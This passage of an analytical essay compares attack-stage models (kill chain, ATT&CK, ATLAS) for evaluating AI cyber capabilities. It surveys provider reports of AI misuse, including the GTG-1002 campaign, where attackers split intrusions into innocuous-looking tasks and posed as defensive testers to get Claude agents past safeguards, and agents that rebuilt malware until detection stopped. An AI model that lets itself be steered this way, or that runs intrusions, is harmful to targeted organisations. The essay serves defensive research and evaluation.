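# The cyber kill chain and MITRE attack frameworks in evaluating AI cyber capabilities

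## The stage models that defenders use to describe cyberattacks

The kill chain, ATT&CK and ATLAS are schemes that computer-security defenders use to divide a cyberattack into parts. An attack on an organisation usually takes several steps. The attacker picks a target, gets into its network, secures continued access, explores the network, and only then steals, encrypts or destroys something. Lockheed Martin, an American defence contractor, published the kill chain in 2011 as seven ordered stages. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, started ATT&CK in 2013 as a catalogue of the goals attackers pursue during an intrusion and the ways they achieve them. It later built ATLAS, a companion catalogue for attacks on AI systems. The term "stage model" covers all three, although only the kill chain has stages in the strict sense.

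Researchers who test AI systems for dangerous abilities have borrowed these stage models. How useful an AI system that solves hacking puzzles would be to a real attacker depends on which parts of the attack were holding the attacker back and whether the puzzles resemble those parts. With a stage model, an evaluator can ask where in an attack the system helps, how much it helps, and which test would measure that. The answers depend a good deal on which stage model the evaluator uses, because each describes the same attack quite differently.

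### The kill chain

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) wrote *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* for defenders facing "advanced persistent threats", well-funded and trained groups that pursue sensitive information over campaigns lasting years. They thought the usual response to break-ins was mistaken in starting only after the attacker was inside and in treating each break-in as the result of a fixable flaw. A fix might not exist, because these groups could use a "zero-day", an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so cannot have patched.

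Their alternative came from the military. American targeting doctrine breaks an attack into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), and calls the whole a chain because a failure at any one step interrupts it. Hutchins and his co-authors turned this around. In their version the enemy has to complete the chain, and the reader of the model wants to interrupt it. The seven stages are:

1. Reconnaissance. The attacker researches and selects targets, for instance by collecting email addresses and working relationships from conference websites.
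2. Weaponization. The attacker joins an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) to a remote-access program and packs the two into something deliverable, often an ordinary-looking document.
3. Delivery. The attacker gets the package to the target. Lockheed Martin's own incident team most often saw email attachments, websites and USB media between 2004 and 2010.
4. Exploitation. The attacker's code runs, usually because of a flaw in an application or operating system, sometimes because a person fell for a trick.
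5. Installation. The attacker puts a backdoor or remote-access program on the machine in order to stay there.
6. Command and control. The compromised machine contacts a server that the attacker runs, and the attacker can now operate it by hand.
7. Actions on objectives. The attacker does what the intrusion was for. Typically this means collecting data and taking it out, but it can also mean corrupting data, making systems unavailable, or using the first machine as a hop to others.

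An attacker must get through every stage in order, so Hutchins and colleagues conclude that "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". To illustrate with numbers that are not from their paper, suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of success at each of the seven stages, and the stages are independent. The chance of completing all seven is then 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If the defender blocks any one stage completely, that chance falls to zero.

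Of course a persistent attacker who fails will try again, and the paper's more interesting claim is about what happens then. Attackers reuse tools and servers because building everything afresh for each attempt would be uneconomical. Each failed attempt therefore teaches the defender something that will recognise the next one. To organise this, the paper sets out a grid with the seven stages down the side and six defensive actions across the top: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. At the exploitation stage, for example, monitoring software on the machine can detect an exploit, and patching denies it altogether. The empty cells show a defender where to spend money next. (The "destroy" column is empty all the way down.)

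The paper's case study covers three emails sent in March 2009 to targets that Lockheed Martin's team was watching. The first, on 3 March, went to five people, posed as a message about an aerospace conference, and carried a PDF that exploited a flaw Adobe had announced but not yet patched. A similar message about a missile-defence conference followed the next day. The third, on 23 March, had the subject line "Celebrities Without Makeup" and carried a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw neither Microsoft nor the other defenders had known about. A defence that depended on recognising the exploit would have missed it. But the attackers had kept the same backdoor, control server and method of disguising the payload, and had sent the message through an internet address they had used on 4 March. The defenders blocked the email, and none of the three attempts reached the seventh stage.

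This is one company's account of one attacker, chosen to illustrate the method, so it cannot show how often the method works. It does show that the method depends on attackers reusing their tools. If new tools became so easy to make that attackers stopped reusing old ones, defenders would have fewer repeated traces to detect, and the chain would be harder to break at the stages where they had been breaking it.

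Six of the kill chain's seven stages cover reaching and controlling one machine, and the seventh covers everything after that. Lateral movement, the spread from the first machine to others in the same network, therefore has no stage of its own. Later schemes such as the Unified Kill Chain try to fill this gap.

### ATT&CK

MITRE started with what attackers do after they break in, a part of the attack that the kill chain compresses. According to Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) in *MITRE ATT&CK*, MITRE opened a live section of its corporate network to researchers in 2010, under a project called FMX. One team imitated known attackers inside the network while another tried to detect them, on the assumption that the break-in had already happened. Both teams needed a common list of what attackers do. MITRE drew up the first one in September 2013 and released it publicly in May 2015, with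 96 techniques under nine tactics.

The catalogue has three main levels. A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, such as obtaining account credentials. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, such as extracting stored credentials from an operating system. A procedure is the specific way an attacker has carried out a technique in a real incident, including the tools used. Since 2020 MITRE has also divided many techniques into sub-techniques, because some entries had grown very broad while others described one narrow behaviour.

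An action's tactic label depends on the attacker's goal, even when the action looks the same from outside. Strom et al. give the example of deleting files, which is defence evasion if the attacker is covering tracks but Impact, the tactic for damage and disruption, if the attacker wants to hurt the victim. One technique can also serve several goals. A scheduled task can keep an attacker on a machine after a restart and give the attacker higher permissions. MITRE therefore treats tactics as tags and attaches as many to a technique as apply.

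That is also why the columns of the ATT&CK matrix, the large chart in which MITRE displays the catalogue, do not form a timeline. They run from Reconnaissance on the left to Impact on the right, but MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the tactics as "unordered" and adds that they may not all occur in a single intrusion, because an attacker's goals change as the operation goes on. An attacker who has just moved to a new machine will want to explore it, perhaps steal credentials there, and then move again. The kill chain has a fixed order because its purpose is to show where defenders can interrupt an attack. MITRE wanted to name behaviour precisely enough to detect it, and order matters much less for that.

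The AI evaluations of 2025 used a list of 14 tactics for "enterprise" systems, meaning ordinary office networks and cloud services. MITRE's *Enterprise Framework* (2023), a poster of the matrix, has the same 14. The goals in the table below paraphrase the one-line definitions on MITRE's website, except for Defense Evasion, which is no longer on the list.

| Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do |
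|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning the operation |
| Resource Development | Acquire the accounts, servers or tools the operation needs |
| Initial Access | Get into the network |
| Execution | Run malicious code |
| Persistence | Keep the foothold |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher-level permissions |
| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection, by hiding or by disabling defences |
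| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Learn how the victim's environment is laid out |
| Lateral Movement | Move through that environment |
| Collection | Gather the data of interest |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised machines and direct them |
| Exfiltration | Take the data out |
| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data |

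MITRE's current list has 15 tactics. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for version 19, released on 28 April, Defense Evasion was split into Stealth, for attackers who hide or pass as normal activity, and Defense Impairment, for attackers who break the security tools themselves. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for version 20, released on 13 October, list the same 15 tactics, with 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques.

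Results from before and after the change can be hard to compare because Stealth inherited its MITRE tactic code, TA0005, from Defense Evasion. A 2025 result filed under TA0005 may include attacks that disabled security software, while a result filed under the same code today should not. *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025) had already warned that tools built on ATT&CK usually stay tied to the version they were built with, while MITRE updates the catalogue twice a year. The same problem affects AI evaluations that sort their tasks by tactic. A 2025 study that covers 14 tactics covers all those that existed at the time, and its results should be reported with the ATT&CK version number.

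MITRE once counted data gathering as part of the Exfiltration tactic, then separated the two because they happen at different times and leave different traces. It added Impact only in 2019, after ransomware and disk-wiping attacks had shown that the older tactics mostly described the theft of secrets. The number of tactics therefore reflects the distinctions defenders have found useful. The tactics do not necessarily represent equal shares of the effort in an attack, so an average score across them has no clear meaning unless someone decides how to weight them.

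ATT&CK's main strength is its basis in evidence. MITRE draws most of the catalogue from public reports of real incidents, and adds some published research by professional testers on methods that attackers tend to adopt. This keeps out theoretical attacks that nobody uses. But Strom and colleagues concede that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public, so an evaluator cannot use the catalogue to judge how common a technique is overall. ATT&CK might also have no entry for a new kind of attack invented by an AI system until somebody had seen it and documented it.

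The same paper cautions defenders against treating the matrix as a checklist. A technique may have many procedures, nobody can know them all in advance, and a product that detects one has not "covered" the technique. Likewise, testing an AI model on one procedure shows only whether it can perform the technique in that way, on one kind of system. A model that fails the test might still manage another procedure.

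### ATLAS

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is organized into tactics and techniques, as ATT&CK is, and several tactics appear in both. ATT&CK covers attacks on computers and networks regardless of what they run, while ATLAS covers attacks that target an AI system or use one as the way in.

MITRE links the reconnaissance tactic in ATLAS to its ATT&CK counterpart, but in ATLAS the attacker wants to know which AI capabilities the victim uses, in order to tailor the attack to those models. MITRE's exercises based on ATLAS also focus on the victim's AI. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a research centre at MITRE, describes a project whose first practice scenarios included prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text that a language model reads and follows as though it were a legitimate instruction.

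ATLAS's name therefore misleads people who want to classify an attack carried out with AI, because most of the catalogue is no help to them. By 2025, however, it had entries for attackers who obtain generative AI tools, for targeted phishing conducted through a language model, and for the creation of deepfakes. In all of these, the attacker uses AI and the victim need not own any.

ATT&CK now covers AI too. Text from version 19, as reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, describes attackers who fabricate audio, images and video using AI tools, among other means. MITRE says that version 20 adds further "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. ATT&CK is more suitable than ATLAS for assessing how much AI helps someone break into an ordinary network, while ATLAS is better when the target is itself an AI system,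 such as a company's AI assistant with access to the company's files.

### One ransomware attack under both sets of labels

The 2022 attacks on Albanian government networks illustrate the differences between the models. Attackers linked to the Iranian state struck in July and September, in a campaign that MITRE lists as HomeLand Justice. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, they combined ransomware (software that encrypts a victim's files), "wiper" malware that destroys data, and leaks of sensitive information. The FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reported jointly in September 2022 that the attackers had broken in about 14 months before using the ransomware. The table follows the rough order of events in that report and applies the definitions above.

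| What the attackers did | Kill chain stage | ATT&CK tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Broke in through a known flaw in a server exposed to the internet | Delivery; exploitation | Initial Access |
| Kept remote access to the network for about a year | Installation; command and control | Persistence; Command and Control |
| Took email out of the network from time to time | Actions on objectives | Collection; Exfiltration |
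| Surveyed the network | Actions on objectives | Discovery |
| Harvested account credentials | Actions on objectives | Credential Access |
| Moved to other machines | Actions on objectives | Lateral Movement |
| Encrypted files and wiped disks | Actions on objectives | Impact |
| Leaked stolen information | Actions on objectives | No obvious tactic |

The kill chain column keeps the sequence of events, which helps answer the defender's main question of where somebody could have stopped the attack. It suggests a good answer, which is at the exposed server, by patching a known flaw. But the column gives the same label to six consecutive rows covering the following year, and these include most of what made the attack so bad. Reconnaissance and weaponization have no rows because the published account starts with the break-in. Published accounts often start there, since those two stages take place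 mostly outside the victim's view.

The ATT&CK column distinguishes all six rows. It also supports MITRE's remark about order, since the attackers were already taking email out of the network months before the burst of surveying and credential theft that led up to the ransomware, although Exfiltration is well to the right of both Discovery and Credential Access in the matrix. The column does not show time, so a reader given only the list of tactics could not tell a 14-month operation from a 14-hour one. The leaks also do not fit well in it, because Strom and colleagues confine Impact to attacks on the integrity or availability of data and systems, and a leak affects neither.

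Suppose an AI system is good at stealing credentials but poor at moving between machines. An evaluation built on the kill chain would put both results under "actions on objectives" and could easily hide the difference by averaging them. An evaluation built on ATT&CK would report the two separately but might treat them as unrelated skills, even though the attackers in Albania, as in most intrusions of this kind, needed the credentials to move between machines.

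### Terms from AI evaluation

A capture-the-flag task, or CTF, is a contained security puzzle that the player solves by finding a hidden string of characters, the "flag". CTFs began as contests and training exercises for people. They suit automated testing because a program can check the answer, but each one usually isolates a single problem that the player knows is there. A cyber range is a simulated network in which a person or an AI system attempts a multi-step attack. The player has to find out which machine matters and apply what it learned on one machine to the next, which is closer to the middle rows of the table above.

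An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, in a loop. It acts, reads the result, and chooses the next action. The agent harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, the prompts and some form of memory. A test of an agent measures the model and the harness together, so a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the harness stopped it too early or caused it to lose track of its earlier findings.

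Uplift is how much AI improves an attacker's success, cost, speed or scale compared with the same attacker working without it. A test of the AI alone cannot measure uplift because it lacks that comparison. A model that writes flawless phishing emails gives little uplift in quality to a fluent, practised fraudster, but more to one who does not speak the victim's language. Even the practised fraudster may be able to send far more emails if each one used to take an hour to write.

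All of this uses the stage models for a purpose they were not designed for. MITRE still runs the older kind of evaluation, in which it imitates a known group's attacks and tests how well security vendors' products perform against them. One round was based on Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for tricking people into giving up access, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group. These evaluations hold the attack fixed and test the defence. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, instead studies the attacker's tool by mapping cases of AI misuse onto ATT&CK.

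The kill chain's logic only partly carries over from defence to the evaluation of AI models. A defender can stop an attack by blocking any one stage, but a model that fails at one stage can still be dangerous, because a human attacker can do that stage by hand and leave the rest to the model. A model that helps at only one stage could also matter a great deal if most attackers lacked the resources to complete that stage without it. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to know what resources each stage requires. Hutchins and colleagues recognised in 2011 that the resources attackers must spend are important, but left modelling them to further research.

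## How observed AI misuse is sorted into attack stages

Companies that run AI models can see some of what attackers ask for, because the requests pass through their servers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all publish reports on this misuse, usually sorting it by kill chain stage, ATT&CK tactic, or their own set of phases. The reports are the best public evidence of where in an attack people use AI, but much weaker evidence of where it makes a difference.

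### From an account to a label

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic had found them through automated detection and its own investigators. The team summarized each account's activity, picked out the attacker's actions, and matched each action to a technique in version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics in that version.

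Judgement affects the data before anyone maps it to the catalogue. Attackers whom the detectors miss never appear in the data. Guru and colleagues also left out banned accounts whose records were too thin to map, so the 832 they kept probably lean towards people who used the model heavily. The method is also designed to find malicious customers, so it would have found nobody to ban in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, where the intruders were OpenAI's own test agents.

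The company may then try to identify who is behind an account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) ties one group to Russian espionage because its targets and methods fit, and because public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian group, supports the same conclusion. Stolen access keys make attribution harder. One political activist in the report spent a month using keys stolen from paying customers, which made the activity look like the customers' own.

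Next, an analyst or a classifier has to identify what a request was for. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* describes attackers who posed as students in capture-the-flag competitions. A real student and an intruder might send the same question about a flaw, and the analyst or classifier could not tell from the text alone which of them sent it.

Even a request with an obvious purpose can fit more than one label. If an attacker asks for a program that collects saved passwords, the request fits Resource Development because the attacker is building a tool, and Credential Access because of what the tool is for. Neither label shows whether anyone ran the program on a victim's machine. Guru and colleagues attach the technique for taking data from a local system to 55.9% of their actors, and many of those labels may describe what a program was written to do, whether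 or not anyone ran it.

### Earlier attempts at labelling

Researchers were sorting AI attacks into stages before language models could carry out any. Kaloudi and Li (2020), in *The AI-Based Cyber Threat Landscape*, sorted published examples by stage of the attack life cycle and worked through a hypothetical attack on a smart electricity grid. Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations*, drew about thirty offensive uses of AI from the literature and had a panel from industry, government and academia rank the threats. Both teams relied mostly on attacks that other researchers had shown to be possible, because few real attackers had been caught using AI.

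In *From Promise to Peril*, Abuadbba, Hicks and colleagues (2025) did something similar for language models, using seven of the 14 ATT&CK tactics. They judged that models could not sustain an attack from reconnaissance through lateral movement to exfiltration, because models lost track of earlier steps, reasoned poorly over many steps and invented findings. Invented findings have caused attackers some trouble, but the rest of that judgement was soon out of date. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its model for all of those stages.

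The first well-known labels for AI misuse based on real users' activity came in February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI reported on five state-linked groups from Russia, North Korea, Iran and China. Microsoft listed nine techniques in which attackers use language models for help, including reconnaissance, scripting, social engineering and vulnerability research. It said it was working with MITRE to add them to ATT&CK or ATLAS.

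MITRE did not adopt Microsoft's nine labels as a set, probably in part because most of them described familiar techniques carried out with a language model's help. ATT&CK already covered phishing, for example, which is the same technique whether a person or a model drafts the email. MITRE did add an entry to ATT&CK that spring, under Resource Development, for attackers who obtain AI tools, and it has since added other AI entries to both catalogues. In 2026, Guru and colleagues argued that ATT&CK has a different gap, because it cannot record an agent that chains techniques together and decides for itself what to do next. Anthropic was discussing possible additions with MITRE at the time.

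### Google's reports on Gemini

In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), Google's Threat Intelligence Group examined, country by country, how government-backed groups used the company's chatbot, Gemini. Separate chapters cover covert influence campaigns. State-linked groups from more than 20 countries had tried Gemini, according to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Nation State Backed Groups Using AI for Malicious Purposes* (2025) reports that they wanted help with code and scripts, information about possible targets, research on publicly known vulnerabilities, and support after a break-in.

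Google found that attackers were mostly working faster, and it found no new attack techniques. Their attempts to get around Gemini's safety rules were basic and relied on prompts anyone could find online. Google DeepMind drew on about 12,000 instances of attempted AI use in attacks to choose typical attacks for its study of costs.

By November 2025, Google (2025) was reporting that attackers had begun to deploy malware that used AI while running, and that some of it could change its behaviour during execution. The next update, the February 2026 edition of the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), was more restrained, again describing productivity gains, mainly in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* adds that Google had seen no "paradigm shift" so far.

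The February edition also shows that a claim about attack stages can be broader than the cases behind it. @IT's *「攻撃者もAIリソースが欲しい」 Googleが暴く9つの最新AI悪用事例* (2026), a Japanese summary, reports Google as saying that state-backed groups used AI in every phase of an attack, from the initial compromise through privilege escalation and lateral movement to the completion of the mission. But the nine cases in the summary mainly concern activities such as profiling targets, phishing, and writing malware and tools, rather than work inside a victim's network. "Every phase" could mean that the groups used AI heavily throughout, or that a phase such as lateral movement was counted because someone asked a single question about it.

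For the May edition, Google used evidence from investigations of break-ins as well as Gemini's records. It reported a zero-day exploit that criminals had apparently developed with AI for use against many victims at once. Google did not think they had used Gemini, but it inferred a model's involvement from the style of the code, which had tutorial-like notes and an invented severity score. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that errors in the criminals' implementation had probably interfered with the exploit's use. The case therefore counts as AI use in exploit development, but perhaps not as a successful attack.

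Google also said in May that attackers, like other users, still used language models most often for research and troubleshooting. Later editions emphasised automation more. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, summarised the September findings by saying that criminals and states were increasingly using AI to automate and scale their attacks. In November, Google described attackers moving from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent frameworks.

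### GTG-1002, phase by phase

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, under close human direction. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a campaign with much less human direction, which the company detected in mid-September. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

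The attackers built an agent harness around Claude Code and connected it to security-testing tools, most of them open source. The harness split the attack into small jobs that looked legitimate individually, then handed them to separate instances of Claude. The attackers also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms doing defensive tests. Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases, and the last column of the table applies MITRE's definitions to them.

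| Phase | What Claude did | What people did | Nearest ATT&CK tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Starting the campaign | Very little | Chose targets and set up the cover story | None |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped many systems at once and looked for weak points | Gave general direction | Reconnaissance; Discovery |
| 3. Finding and exploiting flaws | Found flaws, wrote and tested exploits, broke in once approved | Reviewed the findings and approved the break-in | Initial Access; Execution |
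| 4. Credentials and movement | Gathered credentials, tested where they worked, moved to more systems | Reviewed credentials and authorised access to sensitive systems | Credential Access; Lateral Movement |
| 5. Data collection | Extracted data, sorted it by intelligence value, secured later access | Approved what to take | Collection; Exfiltration; Persistence |
| 6. Documentation | Kept records of the whole operation | Apparently handed access to other teams | None |

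Anthropic's phases match MITRE's tactics only loosely. Its reconnaissance phase includes mapping services inside a network that the attackers had already entered, which MITRE would call Discovery. An evaluator who counted by phase name would place some of Claude's most advanced work at the start of the attack. Guru and colleagues reexamined the campaign and found 30 techniques under 13 tactics.

Anthropic's best-known claim is that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It bases the figure on the pace of activity, the volume of requests and patterns of use, without defining a unit of work. Its worked examples allow a rough check. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and people spent 2 to 10 minutes on review, or about 1% to 14% of the total time. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database and people spent 5 to 20 minutes, which gives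 nearly the same range.

So the headline figure is plausible as a measure of time and, if anything, low. But the examples leave out the work of choosing targets and building the harness. Time is also a poor measure of importance, because several hours of work can depend on the ten minutes a person spends deciding whether to break into a government agency.

Claude also made mistakes, reporting credentials that did not work and presenting publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A count of Claude's actions would include these false leads along with the useful work.

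Outsiders had little evidence they could check. The blog post *Anthropic's AI Attack Story* correctly complains that Anthropic published no file fingerprints, domains or internet addresses, which security companies normally release so that other defenders can search their own networks. These details might have let others confirm that the intrusions happened, but not the 80 to 90% claim, which depends on logs that Anthropic holds. Anthropic's September 2026 report does list addresses and domains for several groups. Anthropic also has interests on both sides, since the case reflects badly on its safeguards and well on its model's abilities.

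### LameHug and the cases of 2026

Some attackers write malware that calls a language model while it runs. In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, described LameHug, a program that attackers had emailed to Ukrainian government bodies. LameHug sent written instructions to a language model over the internet and ran the commands the model returned. The commands surveyed the infected machine and gathered documents, so they belong under Discovery and Collection. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group associated with Russian military intelligence.

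The model may not have helped the attackers much. They had fixed the instructions in advance, so they could presumably have written the commands in advance too. The model may have helped them hide the attack, because commands that vary are harder for security software to recognise. LameHug used an open-weight model, which anybody can download, through a hosting service run by Hugging Face. If the attackers had run their own copy, no provider would have seen the requests.

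PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that Google analysed in its May 2026 edition, is a better example of malware that benefits from having a model in the loop. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen and turns the reply into taps and swipes. Nobody could have scripted all of these actions in advance, because they depend on what the victim's phone is showing.

The best-documented cases of 2026 are in Anthropic's September report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic says it picked them as notable and novel, and that they are not typical misuse. The Russian espionage group mentioned earlier, GTG-20006, used AI from reconnaissance to exfiltration against more than 20 organisations. Its agents also monitored whether security products detected the group's malware, and when one did, they modified and rebuilt the malware until the detection stopped. Rebuilding malware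 this easily undermines Hutchins and colleagues' method, which depends on attackers reusing their tools.

Two intrusions by criminals suspected of links to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, show the effect on speed. In one, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In the other, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. The activist with the stolen keys, working alone, got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.

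GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators, ran agents around the clock searching for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group's automated work reached foreign governments, but its operators carried out hands-on intrusions only against victims inside China. Sorting the group by its most advanced technique would hide this difference between its automated and hands-on work.

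In these cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic adds that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. An attack's level of autonomy is therefore a separate measurement from the damage it does.

### Which parts of an attack fill up

Guru and colleagues found misuse concentrated in preparation and concealment. Of their 832 actors, 69% used Claude to develop capabilities, usually malware, and 84.4% used it for defence evasion. Only 54 actors (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. Impact, exfiltration, privilege escalation and lateral movement together made up 8.7% of all observations. Google's reports, which cover a different model and different users, similarly emphasise research, phishing and code.

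Some of this imbalance would appear even if AI were equally useful throughout an attack. Everyone who attempts an intrusion has to prepare, but only those who get in can move through the network. If, for example, one attacker in ten got in and every successful attacker used AI for lateral movement, lateral movement would still appear in only 10% of accounts. Category size also matters. MITRE listed 64 techniques for evading defences, including those for mobile phones, so an ordinary piece of malware could be given that label in many ways.

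Counting actors instead of observations can also make a tactic look more common. Privilege Escalation accounts for 2.4% of observations and Impact for 2.8%, but Guru and colleagues report that 22.5% of actors used models for those two tactics.

Between 2024 and 2026, the most advanced cases changed more than the typical case. In early 2024, public cases mostly involved research, scripts and phishing text. By late 2025, GTG-1002 had used a model for almost every tactic, and by the summer of 2026, criminals and a lone activist were running agents against many victims. But Guru and colleagues found that the overall concentration of misuse in the early attack stages stayed stable through their year of data, and Google still put research and troubleshooting first in May 2026.

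Between the first and second halves of Guru and colleagues' study, the technique for developing capabilities became 12% less frequent and phishing 8.6% less frequent. Account discovery rose by 8.9% and automated exfiltration by 6.2%. Attackers usually use these two techniques after they have gained access to a system. Over the same period, the share of actors whom Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% to 56.1%.

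That last increase is harder to interpret. The risk score adds up the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Actors who used AI for lateral movement scored 10.5 points higher on average than those who did not, but we would expect them to score higher because the score includes potential impact, and people working inside a victim's network can do more damage. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

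Agents probably also made late-stage activity easier for providers to see. When someone gets a script from a chatbot and uses it elsewhere, the provider may never learn what happened next. An agent has to read the result of each command before choosing the next one, so those results pass through the provider's systems. When attackers switch from chatbots to agents, lateral movement that the provider couldn't see before starts to appear in its records, even if the amount of it hasn't increased.

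### Why frequent use is not uplift

Even when attackers use AI agents, a provider sees only part of an attack. It may see a program being written without learning whether it ran, or see data leave a network without learning what anyone did with it. The model's account can also be wrong, as the operators of the GTG-1002 campaign discovered. Anthropic had to investigate to confirm that campaign's break-ins, and could confirm them at only a handful of about 30 targets.

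Providers also cannot see what attackers do outside their services. Private copies of open-weight models leave no record with any company, and attackers who are careful about secrecy have the most reason to use them. This gap is a little smaller than advertisements on criminal forums suggest. Google found that Xanthorox, advertised as a custom AI tool for crime, combined open-source software with commercial models, including Gemini, so its customers' requests would still have reached a provider.

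Counting requests can also mislead, because a request may achieve nothing and one actor may send thousands. Google observed APT45, a North Korean group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check whether exploits for them worked. Counting prompts would give this group enormous weight. Counting accounts avoids that distortion, but an attacker who asked one idle question about lateral movement counts the same as one who depended on the answer.

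Anthropic's September 2026 report looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of attacks. To compare these attacks with what an attacker could do without AI, it has to rely on analysts' judgement, for example that a campaign would once have needed a team. That judgement may well be right for the activist who got into 14 organisations alone. Measuring the uplift for GTG-20006 would require knowing how long the group took to rebuild detected malware before it had agents, which Anthropic does not report.

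Attackers could even ask for AI help more often at the stages where it makes less difference. An experienced criminal may ask for malware code every day and save an hour each time. Another attacker, who has never worked inside a corporate network, may ask for help with lateral movement only once, but without the answer the attack would have ended on the first machine.

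## Google DeepMind's estimate of what each stage costs an attacker

In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers estimated what each stage of a cyberattack costs an attacker who works without AI. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) had ten security experts estimate the cost of each stage of thirteen famous attacks, to help decide which abilities to test in AI models. The estimates are rough, and the published results take some work to read correctly, but they include enough numbers for a reader to check them.

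### The argument about falling costs

Rodriguez and colleagues think advanced AI is dangerous in this field mainly because it reduces the time, money or expertise needed for stages that used to require a lot. Specialists can spend months finding a single zero-day, and a convincing phishing message may require research on its recipient. Such requirements have limited the most sophisticated attacks to skilled and well-funded groups. If a model does much of the work, those groups can attack more often ("throughput uplift" in the paper's terms), and less skilled groups can attempt attacks that were beyond them ("capability uplift").

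The argument also addresses a practical complaint about AI safety tests, which is that defenders can't tell from the scores what to do. Suppose a model does very well on a CTF about reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. A hospital's security team can't tell from that score whether to buy new protection, rewrite its emergency plans or do nothing. If the team knew that AI had made one stage of a common attack much cheaper, it could try to raise the cost of that stage again.

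To track such changes, Rodriguez and colleagues borrow an idea from the measurement of inflation. Statisticians price the same basket of goods at intervals, because no single price shows what has happened to the cost of living. The researchers propose a "basket" of typical cyberattacks, whose costs evaluators would re-estimate as AI models improve. The framework has four steps:

1. Choose the attacks that go into the basket, and update the choice as attackers change their habits.
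2. Find the bottlenecks in each attack. These are the stages that take the most time, labour or expertise, or that attackers struggle to repeat across many targets.
3. Build tests for those bottlenecks that measure how far a model reduces the cost, for instance by comparing how long the work takes with and without it.
4. Run the tests and combine the results into a "cost differential score" for the model, possibly giving more weight to attacks that are common or serious.

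The score in the fourth step corresponds to the inflation rate, and the weights are the weak point of both. Statisticians base inflation weights on surveys of household spending. There are no such surveys of attackers, so the weights in a cyber basket would rest mostly on judgement.

### From 12,000 attempts to a list of typical attacks

Google's Threat Intelligence Group supplied over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from more than 20 countries. Rodriguez and colleagues sort examples of these by kill chain stage, treating delivery and exploitation as one stage. The table below gives a selection.

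| Stage | Examples of attempted AI use |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researching published vulnerabilities; studying defence organisations |
| Weaponization | Adding encryption to malware; inventing company profiles |
| Delivery and exploitation | Writing more persuasive messages for business email fraud; researching attacks on routers |
| Installation | Installing an email add-in without the user noticing |
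| Command and control | Writing code to read a computer's event log remotely; finding administrators' addresses on a network |
| Actions on objectives | Picking out sensitive documents from large collections; automating the theft of data from email accounts |

The original table has no counts, so it doesn't show how the 12,000 instances divide among the stages. Some of the labels are also debatable. The table puts reverse engineering of security software under both reconnaissance and exploitation, and brainstorming for a public relations campaign under weaponization. It puts looking for administrators' addresses inside a network under command and control, though this would be Discovery in ATT&CK.

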